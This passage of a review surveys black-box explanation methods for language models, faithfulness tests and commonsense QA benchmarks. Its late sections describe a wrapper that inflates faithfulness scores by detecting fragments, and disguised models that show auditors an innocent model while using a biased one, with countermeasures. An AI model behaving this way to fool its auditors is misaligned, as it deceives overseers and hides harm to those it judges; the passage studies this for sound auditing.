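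The borrowed words make the anchors slightly worse. Average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 words and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, which suggests that some anchors contain an unnecessary word. With the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, coverage on another set of film reviews fell further, from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues also list δ as 0.6 for both methods. Under their definition, this requires only a 40 per cent chance that an anchor meets the precision threshold, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues required 95 per cent.

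The memory starts empty, so the method is useful only for someone who explains many similar inputs. Yu and colleagues tested it on classification, not on question answering.

### Input reduction

The deletion procedure for finding a minimal set becomes input reduction if the least important word always goes first. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied it to DrQA, a model that answers questions by picking a phrase from a paragraph. They left the paragraph intact and shortened only the question:

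1. Score each word by leave-one-out.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat until any further deletion would change the answer.

They estimated the scores from gradients to save time, but found that measuring the effect of each deletion directly picked the same words, so someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can follow the same steps. They also considered several of the least important words for deletion at each step, to find the shortest possible question.

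On SQuAD, the questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions and 81 on the originals. When other participants chose between a shortened question and one cut to the same length by removing words at random, they preferred the first only 54 per cent of the time.

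By the definition above, "did" is sufficient because the model gives the same answer to it as to the full question. This doesn't show that the model relied on "did" when it read the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute the unchanged answer to overconfidence, because training had never taught the model to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained it further to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average length of the reduced questions rose to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

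The word scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. The change is milder in the Mia table, where e scores zero in the full question but 0.60 once h is removed. A ranking made at the start therefore can't show which words will be left at the end.

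These results describe models from around 2017, and there is little evidence on current chat models. In a 2025 conference paper, *Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, Hwang, Lee and Lee argue that removing a single word often affects powerful language models so little that leave-one-out gives every word a similar score. If so, a reduction could remove many words before the answer changes, but they don't measure how many. However, a chat model can reply that the question is incomplete, whereas DrQA always had to pick a phrase. Counting such replies as changed answers would stop the reduction earlier.

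### Finding the parts of a document that matter

Testing large pieces of text instead of single words takes less computation. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, applied this approach to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, partly to compare the results with the keywords the models themselves named. They used Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with passages from Wikipedia, and kept only the 311 of 790 questions that GPT-4o got wrong without the passage. Otherwise, the models might have answered some questions from their training alone, without using any part of the text.

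1. Split the passage into three equal parts and ask the question with each part alone. A part is sufficient if the answer is correct.
2. Split each sufficient part into five groups of words.
3. Replace one group at a time with an underscore. A group is necessary if the answer becomes wrong.

Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis say their method takes 16 calls per question, whatever the length of the passage. Counting the steps gives 9, 14 or 19 calls, depending on whether one, two or three parts are sufficient, including one call that collects the model's own keywords. By either count, the method takes far fewer calls than anchors.

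GPT-4o answered 227 of the questions correctly with the full passage. The method found a sufficient part for 177 of them and a necessary group for 149. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 224, 119 and 100. Some of the failures probably follow the same patterns as the Mia example. If each part held one of Mia's three facts, no part would be sufficient. If a sufficient part mentions the answer twice, neither mention counts as necessary.

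The method defines both terms by the correct answer, so it can't explain the model's mistakes. Checking for the model's original answer instead would fix this and remove the need to know the correct answer.

*Explaining Black-Box Language Models* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a small network to choose the words in one pass, without searching each input. During training, the network draws random selections of words, queries the language model with each one, and makes the selections that worked well more likely. The 2026 version also uses a graph of the text's grammatical structure to make the chosen words form more coherent groups. The paper reports better results than existing methods, including some that use gradients. However, its listed tasks are sentiment analysis, summarization and keyword extraction, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for question answering.

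In the 2025 paper, the basic method replaces every word outside the selection with a neutral one such as "the" and penalizes long selections. Given only 10 per cent of the words in a film review, the model under study classified 73 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 86 per cent for the full text and about 50 per cent for words chosen by LIME. The altered reviews hardly seem natural when nine words in ten are "the", although Hwang and colleagues describe them as natural input. They also reward the network for leading the model to the true label rather than to its original answer, so the selected words may be good evidence about the film without being the model's reasons, especially when the model was wrong.

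### Edits found by search

Replacing words with other words, instead of deleting them, can produce a question that still reads normally. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search for the smallest such edit that produces a sufficiently different reply. They call the result a contrastive explanation. In symbols, they look for a prompt x that minimizes

f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, y₀, y) ≥ δ

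Here x₀ and y₀ are the original prompt and reply, y is the reply to x, f counts the replacements, and g measures how much the replies differ in the respect the user cares about. For a multiple-choice question, g could be 1 if the chosen letter changes and 0 otherwise. For free text, one proposed option uses a second model to estimate whether the new reply contradicts the old one. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed its view of a political trend when "right-wing conservatism" in the prompt became "conservatism".

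Their simpler algorithm, m-CELL, works like this:

1. Split the prompt into words or short groups of words.
2. Mask each group in turn and have another model, T5, fill the gap.
3. Send every edited prompt to the model under study and score the replies.
4. Stop if a score reaches δ. Otherwise, keep the best edit and repeat with the groups that haven't changed yet.

With n groups, this takes at most n(n + 1)/2 edited prompts, or 78 for the 12 words about Mia. A 1,000-word document could take about 500,000, so the main algorithm, CELL, has a fixed budget. It starts from several edited prompts, tests variations of each, and uses more and more of the budget on the most promising ones.

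Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the new reply would contradict the original reply. CELL produced far more contradictions, which is encouraging, but the contradiction classifier that judged the replies was the same kind that CELL's search had used as its target.

Searching through many edits also produces false positives. The model gives another answer to the full Mia question 20 per cent of the time, so if ten edits made no difference and each received one reply, there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one apparent flip. An edit should therefore be retested with fresh replies to both the edited and the original prompt before it is shown to a user.

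### Changing one concept at a time

CELL finds whichever edit works. Someone who already has a concept in mind, such as money, can ask what would have happened if only that concept had been different. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, estimate this as a causal effect. For one text x, the effect of changing a concept T to the value t′ is:

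ICaCE = E[f(x′) | x, do(T = t′)] − f(x)

ICaCE stands for "individual causal concept effect". The term do(T = t′) means setting the concept to t′ and letting any consequences follow, instead of looking for texts that already have that value. Gat and colleagues estimate the effect as f(edited text) − f(x), or average this difference over several edited texts. The average effect over all texts is the causal concept effect, or CaCE.

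Comparing texts that happen to differ in a concept can be misleading because concepts often occur together. Suppose that in a collection of stories, 80 per cent of the characters without money are students, compared with 20 per cent of those with money. A model ignores money and gives "friend's house" a probability of 0.70 for students and 0.30 for everyone else. Its average is 0.62 for characters without money and 0.38 for those with it, so money appears to have an effect of 0.24 when its true effect is zero. Being a student is a confounder because it influences both the character's finances and the rest of the text.

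Gat and colleagues deal with this by asking a language model to change the concept and telling it which confounders to hold fixed. Someone first has to identify those confounders by drawing a causal graph of the concepts. If the graph is wrong, the instructions will be wrong.

Writing a new text for every comparison is slow, so they also developed a faster method called matching, which searches a collection of existing texts for one that has a different value of the concept but is otherwise similar to the original. In the example, the comparison would be between a student without money and a student who has some, and it would show no effect. They trained a small model to represent texts so that good matches are close together, using edits by ChatGPT as training examples. Once the model is trained, matching is up to 1,000 times faster than writing edits, but it needs a collection that contains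 a suitable match, which someone with a single question won't have.

Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect, even if it gets the sizes of the effects wrong. If rain truly raised the probability of "friend's house" by 0.10 in those invented stories, the naive comparison would fail this test because it would rank money above rain. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, whereas any method that only analyses the observed data can fail. They prove the second claim by adding a hidden confounder that reverses the true order of two effects but leaves the observed texts the same.

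The positive half of the theorem assumes that the edited texts produce, on average, the same predictions as a real intervention would, but it doesn't show that a given language model writes such edits. It is also about averages over many texts, so it doesn't guarantee the right ranking for a single question like Mia's.

The experiments support the approach for text classification. Gat and colleagues estimated the effects of 24 concept changes on five models, using CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. Edits written by a language model gave strong explanations, their matching method did better than the other matching methods, and averaging over several edits or matches improved every method tested. They found similar patterns on a second dataset of people's stances on topics such as abortion. However, GPT-4 wrote the reference edits for that dataset, which may favour explanations that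 also rely on a language model.

In the Mia example, suppose a second model has to change "had no money" to its opposite and writes, "Mia was hungry after a long day of meetings and had plenty of money." The probability of "friend's house" falls from 0.80 to 0.05 (all figures here are invented), so the estimated effect is −0.75. But the edit also gives Mia a job and removes the fact that she had not eaten all day.

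A control edit can separate these changes. "Mia was hungry after a long day of meetings and had no money" keeps the unintended changes but restores the original fact about money. If it scores 0.65, the unintended changes account for 0.15 of the fall and money for the other 0.60. Averaging over several edits can also help. If three different edits score 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, the average effect is −0.69. Averaging reduces random side effects, but not those that all the edits share, such as a tendency to mention work whenever someone has money.

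Changing one fact in a question can reasonably change others. Mia may not have eaten all day because she had no money, so with plenty of money she would probably have had lunch. An edit that also changes whether she has eaten measures the total effect of money on the answer, while one that leaves it fixed measures only the direct effect. Both are legitimate, but the instructions to the second model have to specify which one to produce. A question as short as Mia's is easier to edit by hand.

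## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two claims. For example, an explanation might say, "The model chose the friend's house because Mia was hungry and had no money." As a claim about behaviour, this means the model would answer differently if Mia had money or showed no sign of hunger. As a claim about process, it means the model's calculations included something like a hungry person with no money looking for a meal. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can test only the claim about behaviour.

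### What outputs can settle

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, giving sorting algorithms as a counterexample, because two algorithms can produce the same output through different steps.

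Suppose one model applies the rule "no money plus any sign of hunger", and another looks up the eight wordings of the Mia question in a stored table. The rule predicts both models' outputs for those wordings but describes how only one of them works. A new wording, such as "Mia had skipped lunch and her card was declined", could distinguish them, because the table has no entry for it. More varied tests rule out more processes, but more than one process could always have produced the outputs seen so far.

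Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the calculation it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic can nearly always find such an input. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the method to be useful. They leave open the problem of how to measure the degree of faithfulness in general.

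Two of their guidelines are easier to apply. Tests of faithfulness shouldn't use people's opinions of an explanation, and they shouldn't use the correct answers, because a method has to explain mistakes too. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

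### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and fidelity

The usual tests of behaviour remove the rationale, or remove everything else. DeYoung and colleagues made both measures standard in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. If N is the full set of units and R is the rationale:

comprehensiveness(R) = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency(R) = v(N) − v(R)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. On the invented Mia table, the results are:

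| Rationale, R | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| h (or e) | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| h, e | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| h, m (or e, m) | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
| h, e, m | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |

Comprehensiveness alone can't distinguish m from the better rationale of h and m, because removing either rationale lowers the answer's probability by 0.70. Sufficiency can, because keeping only m lowers the probability by 0.60, while keeping h and m doesn't lower it. Removing h and e together lowers the probability by 0.60, although removing h or e alone doesn't lower it.

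Comprehensiveness can also fall when a rationale grows. The whole question scores 0.60, less than m alone, because the model gives "friend's house" a higher probability with no facts than with hunger alone. Removing m leaves h and e, so the comprehensiveness of m is, by definition, the sufficiency of h and e.

Fidelity applies to surrogates. For a surrogate g, a common measure is R²:

fidelity = 1 − Σ (v(S) − g(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²

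The sums cover every tested set S, and v̄ is the average of v over those sets. The simple surrogate that predicts 0.80 if m is present and 0.10 otherwise has a fidelity of 1 on the full question and its single deletions, but only 0.55 on all eight rows. Jacovi and Goldberg instead describe fidelity as the share of the model's decisions that the surrogate gets right. By that measure, the same surrogate scores seven out of eight, or 0.875.

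Most methods return scores instead of a set, so a tester has to decide how many of the top-scoring units to count as the rationale. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages sufficiency over rationales that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. Papers also differ in whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the formula so that higher is better, which can easily mislead anyone comparing numbers across papers.

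### When the test repeats the method

The comprehensiveness of a one-unit rationale is that unit's leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out on that test. This guarantee doesn't hold for larger rationales, because leave-one-out can miss units that repeat each other. But the method and the test are still similar, since both remove parts of the input. Lyu and colleagues regard this similarity as the most basic problem with removal tests, which in effect treat one kind of explanation, based on changing the input, as the truth.

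In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) explained how BERT sorted 89 newsgroup posts by topic, then replaced the highest-ranked words with padding. Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.89 and LIME 0.69, while four methods based on attention or gradients scored between 0.13 and 0.44. Lu and Ma suggest that gradients may not capture how words affect such a complex model. The test may also have favored Shapley values and LIME, because they too compute their scores by altering words.

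Circularity can't be the full explanation, though. Lu and Ma also gave GPT-4 the text and BERT's predicted topic, and asked it to pick out the influential words without running BERT. Its choices scored 0.58, better than all four attention and gradient methods. Presumably BERT relied on the same obvious topic words that GPT-4 picked. A good score therefore doesn't show that an explanation came from studying the model.

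Hase and colleagues searched directly for the words that score best on these tests. Given about 1,000 model runs, even a search that tried random sets of words and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more careful search reached a comprehensiveness of 73 points out of 100 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, compared with 52 for LIME. Searching is a sensible way to find the words whose removal affects the model's output most, but the score that guided the search can't also count as independent evidence for the result.

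Researchers can test an explanation with a kind of change that the method didn't use, such as fluent edits for an explanation based on deletions. They can also train a model so that they know in advance what a faithful explanation must include. Lyu and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers shuffle the labels of a dataset, then change every article to "the" in texts with one label and to "a" in texts with the other. A model that learns to predict the new labels must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to point to them. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way, but they can vet a method on an open model first. Lyu and colleagues rightly treat passing this test as a minimum requirement, since a method might find a planted article and still fail on an ordinary question.

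### Inputs unlike normal text

A common objection to removal tests is that the score may fall because the text is broken, not because the missing words mattered. Hase and colleagues consider this objection incomplete because, for a given trained model, removing the words certainly caused the fall. Their own objection is about how readers interpret the fall.

Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But the model has learned nothing relevant to off-distribution inputs, so its output on them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask, which never appeared in training, so every explanation of this model would compare its real output with one that the training data did not shape.

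Their remedy is to train the model on damaged texts as well. They added a copy of each training example with the same label but with 50 to 95 per cent of its words masked at random. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 for LIME and from 73 to 48 for the careful search. This suggests that a good part of the original scores came from the models' reactions to damaged text. But the retrained model isn't the one people were using, a problem Lyu and colleagues also raise about an earlier retraining method. Also, nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-6 Astra.

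Choosing an operator that disrupts the text less is more practical, but the best choice depends on the model. For BERT and a close relative, Hase and colleagues found masks among the least disruptive options. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found the opposite for an instruction-tuned version of Google's small model Gemma. They counted a text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original sentences. Masking made 93 to 99 per cent of film-review sentences off-distribution, and deletion 20 to 81 per cent, depending on the method used to choose the words. When a second language model rewrote the chosen words, the share was 1 to 11 per cent.

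They then used such rewrites as a test of faithfulness:

1. Mask the 10 per cent of words that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Have an editor model fill the gaps so as to push the answer towards the runner-up.
3. If the answer doesn't change, mask another 10 per cent, up to half the text.
4. Count the share of words masked. A lower share means a more faithful explanation.

With a version of Gemma trained to classify film reviews, the best gradient method needed 32 to 35 per cent of the words in short reviews, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for random choices. Kernel SHAP did no better than random. With the instruction-tuned version, the best methods were only about four percentage points better than random on the same reviews, and none was consistently better than random on news topics. Kernel SHAP's results depend on how many altered texts it samples, so its poor performance here doesn't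 necessarily apply to Shapley values in general. In Lu and Ma's results, by contrast, Shapley values usually came first.

Fluent edits also have a problem, because the editor can add information. If an explanation of the Mia answer ranked "hungry" first, an editor could replace it with "on her way to a restaurant" and change the answer immediately. The word would then score well even if removing it had no effect. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may exploit the model's shortcuts in this way. They tested only classification and left question answering for later work.

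### Comparing an explanation with random words

A raw score of 0.62 means little without knowing what random words would score. In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test around that comparison. They first calculate how much of the answer's score survives when the model sees only the rationale:

retention(R) = (v(R) − v(none)) / (v(N) − v(none))

They then draw 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the rationale, calculate their retention in the same way, and report the share that the rationale beats. Because the random sets are damaged in the same way as the rationale, much of the off-distribution effect should cancel out.

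The same comparison gives a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

In one of Basu and Chakraborty's illustrations, a rationale beats 46 of 50 random sets. They describe this 92 per cent win rate as strong faithfulness, but four sets did at least as well as the rationale, so p is 5/51, or about 0.10. A rationale has to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

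Every test used two operators. Deletion removes all the words outside the rationale. "Retrieval infill" replaces them with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that would reveal the label. The main tests excluded masks because masks had produced degenerate outputs. With GPT-2, masks had cut the win rate of attention scores from 60 per cent to 13 per cent.

The main study covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets and six other languages. The results with deletion and infill differed most for Llama 3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with infill. For gradient scores on the same model and dataset, it was 83.7 per cent with deletion and 83.4 per cent with infill. Attention therefore did slightly better than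 gradients with deletion but much worse with infill.

That case is an outlier. Across the 21 pairings of a model and a short-text dataset, the median gap between operators was 1.7 percentage points for attention scores, and deletion gave the higher rate in 14. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. The choice of operator usually matters little, but a result from one operator alone doesn't show whether it is an exception. The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI, gradient scores had a win rate of 15 per cent with one prompt and 69 per cent with another.

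In English, 18 of the 56 win rates with deletion were below 50 per cent, and 14 of those 18 came from gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. The label is too strong for many of them, because nine of the win rates are between 45 and 50 per cent and the paper's confidence intervals for mid-range results extend about five points either way. Only two are below 40 per cent.

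Redundancy can also lower a win rate unfairly, because a tie counts as a loss. For Mia, the rationale of h and m has a retention of 1. Of the three possible random sets of two facts, one is the same set, another (e and m) does equally well, and only h with e does worse, so the win rate is 33 per cent. The incomplete rationale m has a retention of zero but does better than both h and e, so its win rate is 67 per cent. Win rates for rationales of different sizes therefore aren't comparable, and a low one may just mean that other words would have worked equally well.

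Basu and Chakraborty also compared faithfulness with plausibility. For three models on e-SNLI, they found no correlation between the win rate and how much each rationale overlapped with the words people had marked (all six coefficients were between −0.02 and 0.04). With 350 to 490 examples per test, they could have missed only a weak correlation, of up to about 0.1. Lu and Ma concluded that the two qualities can go together, because Shapley values and LIME did well on both. The findings are compatible, because some methods may be both more faithful and more plausible than others, even though agreement with people doesn't show which of a given method's explanations to trust.

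The main results are for attention and gradient scores, which can't be computed from inputs and outputs alone, so they are evidence about how tests of faithfulness behave, not about LIME or leave-one-out on language models. Basu and Chakraborty graded LIME only on BERT, in an appendix. LIME beat random words significantly in 11 per cent of short film reviews and in none of the examples from the other four datasets. No method had a significant result on BoolQ or on MultiRC, which also asks questions about passages. These zeros are weaker evidence than they look because, with 500 examples and 100 random sets each, the paper's correction for multiple testing can find only no significant examples or at least 50.

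An outsider can run the ICE test because it needs only the answer's score. Testing one explanation with two operators and 50 random sets requires 104 wordings. Sampling 100 replies to each wording costs about $104 in output at the price used earlier, more than three times the cost of a leave-one-out explanation of a 30-word question.

### Scores that rise when more words stay

Comparing explanations of different sizes is a problem in other tests too. Some researchers avoid a sharp cutoff between important and unimportant words by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method assigning higher importance scores on average will keep more of the text, and may do well for that reason alone.

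The Mia table shows how badly this can go wrong. An explanation that gives all three facts a score of 0.9 doesn't show which of them matters, but it keeps nearly everything, so the expected probability of "friend's house" is 0.72. The Shapley values of 0.067, 0.067 and 0.467 are far more informative, but they keep so little that the expected probability is 0.23.

Huang and Chan found the same effect with Llama 3.1 on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept 8 to 21. On the original version of soft sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132. Only Huang and Chan's own method did better, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words. The next best method got 0.089.

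Their solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score meets the same target. If both Mia explanations have an average of 0.20, the Shapley values lead by 0.23 to 0.21. The lead is small because so few facts remain at that level. In the experiments, random scores fell to last place on sufficiency for both models tested. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat some real methods, including plain attention for one model and plain gradients for the other.

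These results also weaken the case for ReAGent, the word-replacement method that Zhao and Shan had found consistently more faithful than seven others. It came second to last on the corrected sufficiency measure for both models, although Huang and Chan ran it with faster settings. Their test blanks out words inside the model, so someone without access to the model's internals can't reproduce it exactly. But the same bias can affect any comparison in which one explanation highlights more text than another. Keeping the same number of words for each explanation removes it.

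### Inflating a score on purpose

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's developer can raise its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a single explanation. They put a wrapper around an existing model, with a detector that recognizes whether an input is a normal text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale missing:

- For a normal text, the wrapper returns the model's usual output.
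- For a rationale on its own, it returns the predicted answer with a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives that answer a probability of 0.

In the Mia example, a perfect wrapper would give any rationale the highest possible comprehensiveness, 0.80, and the lowest possible sufficiency, −0.20. Even "hungry" alone would get these ideal scores, although its comprehensiveness in the original table is zero.

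With BERT on BoolQ, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients from 0.03 to 0.73 without changing accuracy on normal inputs. On film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, while LIME scored 0.38 without the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a set of measures that uses a separate evaluator model and was meant to detect explanations that merely encode the answer.

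Few developers are likely to cheat in exactly this way. The experiment matters more because it shows that two models can give the same answers and explanations for every normal question and still get very different faithfulness scores, purely because they treat fragments differently. Models can differ in this way by accident, even when no one is trying to cheat. Hase and colleagues raised a milder version of this objection.

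### Models built to look innocent

A developer can use the same trick to change the explanation itself. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that wants to use a biased model but has to let regulators query it. The company trains a detector to tell real cases from the artificial ones that explanation methods generate, then sends real cases to the biased model and artificial ones to a harmless model. LIME and SHAP learn mostly from artificial cases, so they describe the harmless model.

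Slack and colleagues tested this on tables of data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. The biased models used only race or, for the loans, gender. When the harmless model relied on a single irrelevant feature, LIME ranked that feature first in every test case for two datasets and in 91 per cent for the third. SHAP ranked a feature other than race or gender first in 84 to 100 per cent of cases.

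The disguise worked only if the detector was reasonably accurate, and disguises designed for LIME failed against SHAP. With disguises designed for SHAP, the detector sometimes mistook real cases for artificial ones, so the disguised model agreed with the biased one on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases. Changing LIME's settings for closeness did not affect whether the disguise worked.

None of these experiments used a language model. But a sentence with half its words missing is easy to recognize, so the same approach could plausibly work on text. Suppose a model answers the Mia question according to her name, but switches to a sensible rule about money whenever the text looks damaged. An explanation based on deletions would describe the rule about money.

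Changing "Mia" to "Daniel" in an otherwise intact question would expose this model, because there would be no damaged text for the detector to detect. Fluent edits are therefore the most useful check when a developer might have something to hide. Comparing real questions that differ in the suspicious detail works for the same reason. A second explanation method helps if it generates a different kind of artificial input, as SHAP did against a disguise built for LIME. More samples from the same method don't help, because the disguise will work on those too.

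### Judging a reported score

Someone who reads that an explanation method is "faithful" can check the claim in this order:

1. Find the formula, the direction in which higher is better, and the share of words that the rationale contains. If competing methods kept different amounts of text, their scores aren't comparable.
2. Check whether the test changes the input in the same way as the method does. If so, expect the method to have an advantage.
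3. Look for random rationales of the same size. Without them, there is no way to tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.40 is good.
4. Calculate the p-value if the paper gives only a win rate for a single example, and check the confidence interval if it gives an average over many.
5. Look for a second operator, ideally a fluent edit. If the two disagree, report both results.
6. Check which model the researchers used. A result for BERT, or for a model trained on one task, may not hold for a chat model.
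7. Make sure that neither human highlights nor correct answers went into the score. If they did, it measures something other than faithfulness.
8. If the model's owner benefits from a good result, repeat a few of the tests with ordinary-looking questions that the owner hasn't seen.

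## What commonsense question-answering benchmarks can test

Researchers who test explanation methods on commonsense questions usually take the questions from public benchmarks, some of which include people's explanations of the answers. Most of these benchmarks were designed to measure accuracy, and faults in their questions, labels and explanations can distort the results.

### CommonsenseQA, CoS-E and ECQA

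CommonsenseQA is the benchmark most like the Mia question. Its questions are short, with five options and no accompanying text. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (*CommonsenseQA*, 2018) built it from ConceptNet, a graph that links everyday concepts by relations such as "at location". Workers saw one concept and three others linked to it by the same relation, for example "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". They wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its answer, and added two more wrong options to each. "Bridge" is the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?"

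These groups are useful for testing explanations because their questions share three options but have different answers. A model that ignored the question and always chose the same shared option could get only one of the three questions right.

The paper that introduced CommonsenseQA (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2019) describes 12,247 questions, though the released version has 12,102. Two workers other than the question's writer tried to answer each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This check is lenient, and some of the labels are doubtful. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had five people rate how plausible each option was on its own, for 125 of the questions. In 22.4 per cent of these, the option with the highest average rating was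 not the official answer. Judging from the paper's averages, the official answer was rated only about half a point lower on a five-point scale, but most of these questions had a visible problem, such as ambiguity.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues added human explanations, called CoS-E, to 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions. One worker per question highlighted the words that justified the answer and wrote a short reason. The workers saw the correct answer first and couldn't continue without highlighting something, even if no word seemed decisive. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many of the reasons were still noisy after their quality checks.

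Knowing the answer may have influenced which words the workers highlighted. On an earlier version of CommonsenseQA with three options per question, BERT answered 63.8 per cent of the validation questions correctly. When Rajani and colleagues added the highlighted words to its input, accuracy rose to 70.0 per cent, although those words were already in the question. The highlights may have helped by marking the relevant words, or the workers' choice of words may have hinted at the answer. With the highlighted words but no question, accuracy was 53.0 per cent, so the highlights also left out words that the model could use.

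*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) presents ECQA, which gives reasons for the correct option and against each of the others for all 10,962 training and validation questions. One question is "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air. The official answer is "air", and the CoS-E reason is "A frisbee floats on air." In ECQA, the reasons against the other options are that a frisbee can be outside or in a park even when nobody is playing, and on a roof or in a tree after play.

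When three judges compared the two sets of explanations on 100 questions, they preferred ECQA's overall in 92 per cent of cases. But the frisbee example also shows how annotators can end up defending a label. A frisbee in play is normally outside too, and "outside" isn't wrong just because a frisbee can also be there at other times. ECQA's annotators marked only 32 questions (0.3 per cent) as ambiguous, far below the share of problem questions that Palta and colleagues found, perhaps because ECQA's annotators saw the official answer.

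CoS-E and ECQA explain the official answer, regardless of which answer a model gives. If a model wrongly chooses "park", for example, CoS-E has no highlights for that choice, and ECQA has only a reason against it.

### COPA, PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA

COPA has 500 development and 500 test questions, each asking which of two alternatives is the more likely cause or effect of an event. PIQA questions also have two options, each a way of doing an everyday physical task. With only two options, an evaluator can easily see which one an edit to the question favours, but a random guess is right half the time. OpenBookQA tests science more than everyday knowledge. It comes with a collection of facts, so an evaluator can add a relevant fact to a question and see whether the answer changes.

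In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely ending to a description from four options. In one example from *HellaSwag* (2019), a bearded man talks to a camera and makes faces. The correct ending has him pick up a razor and start shaving, while one of the wrong endings has him eating on a ladder.

An early GPT model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them are poor. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation items, after comparing its labels with people's on a sample. Gemini flagged utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1 per cent of items and more than one correct ending in 8.0 per cent. It flagged language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6 per cent of items, but in only 24.1 per cent of correct endings. A model could often use such errors to rule out wrong endings without predicting what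 happens next.

### Knowledge that the question leaves out

The answer to the Mia question depends on knowing that restaurants charge for meals and friends usually don't. Neither fact is stated in the question, so highlighting its words can't show that step of the reasoning. Most CommonsenseQA questions have this difficulty, because Talmor and colleagues wanted questions that people could answer from background knowledge alone.

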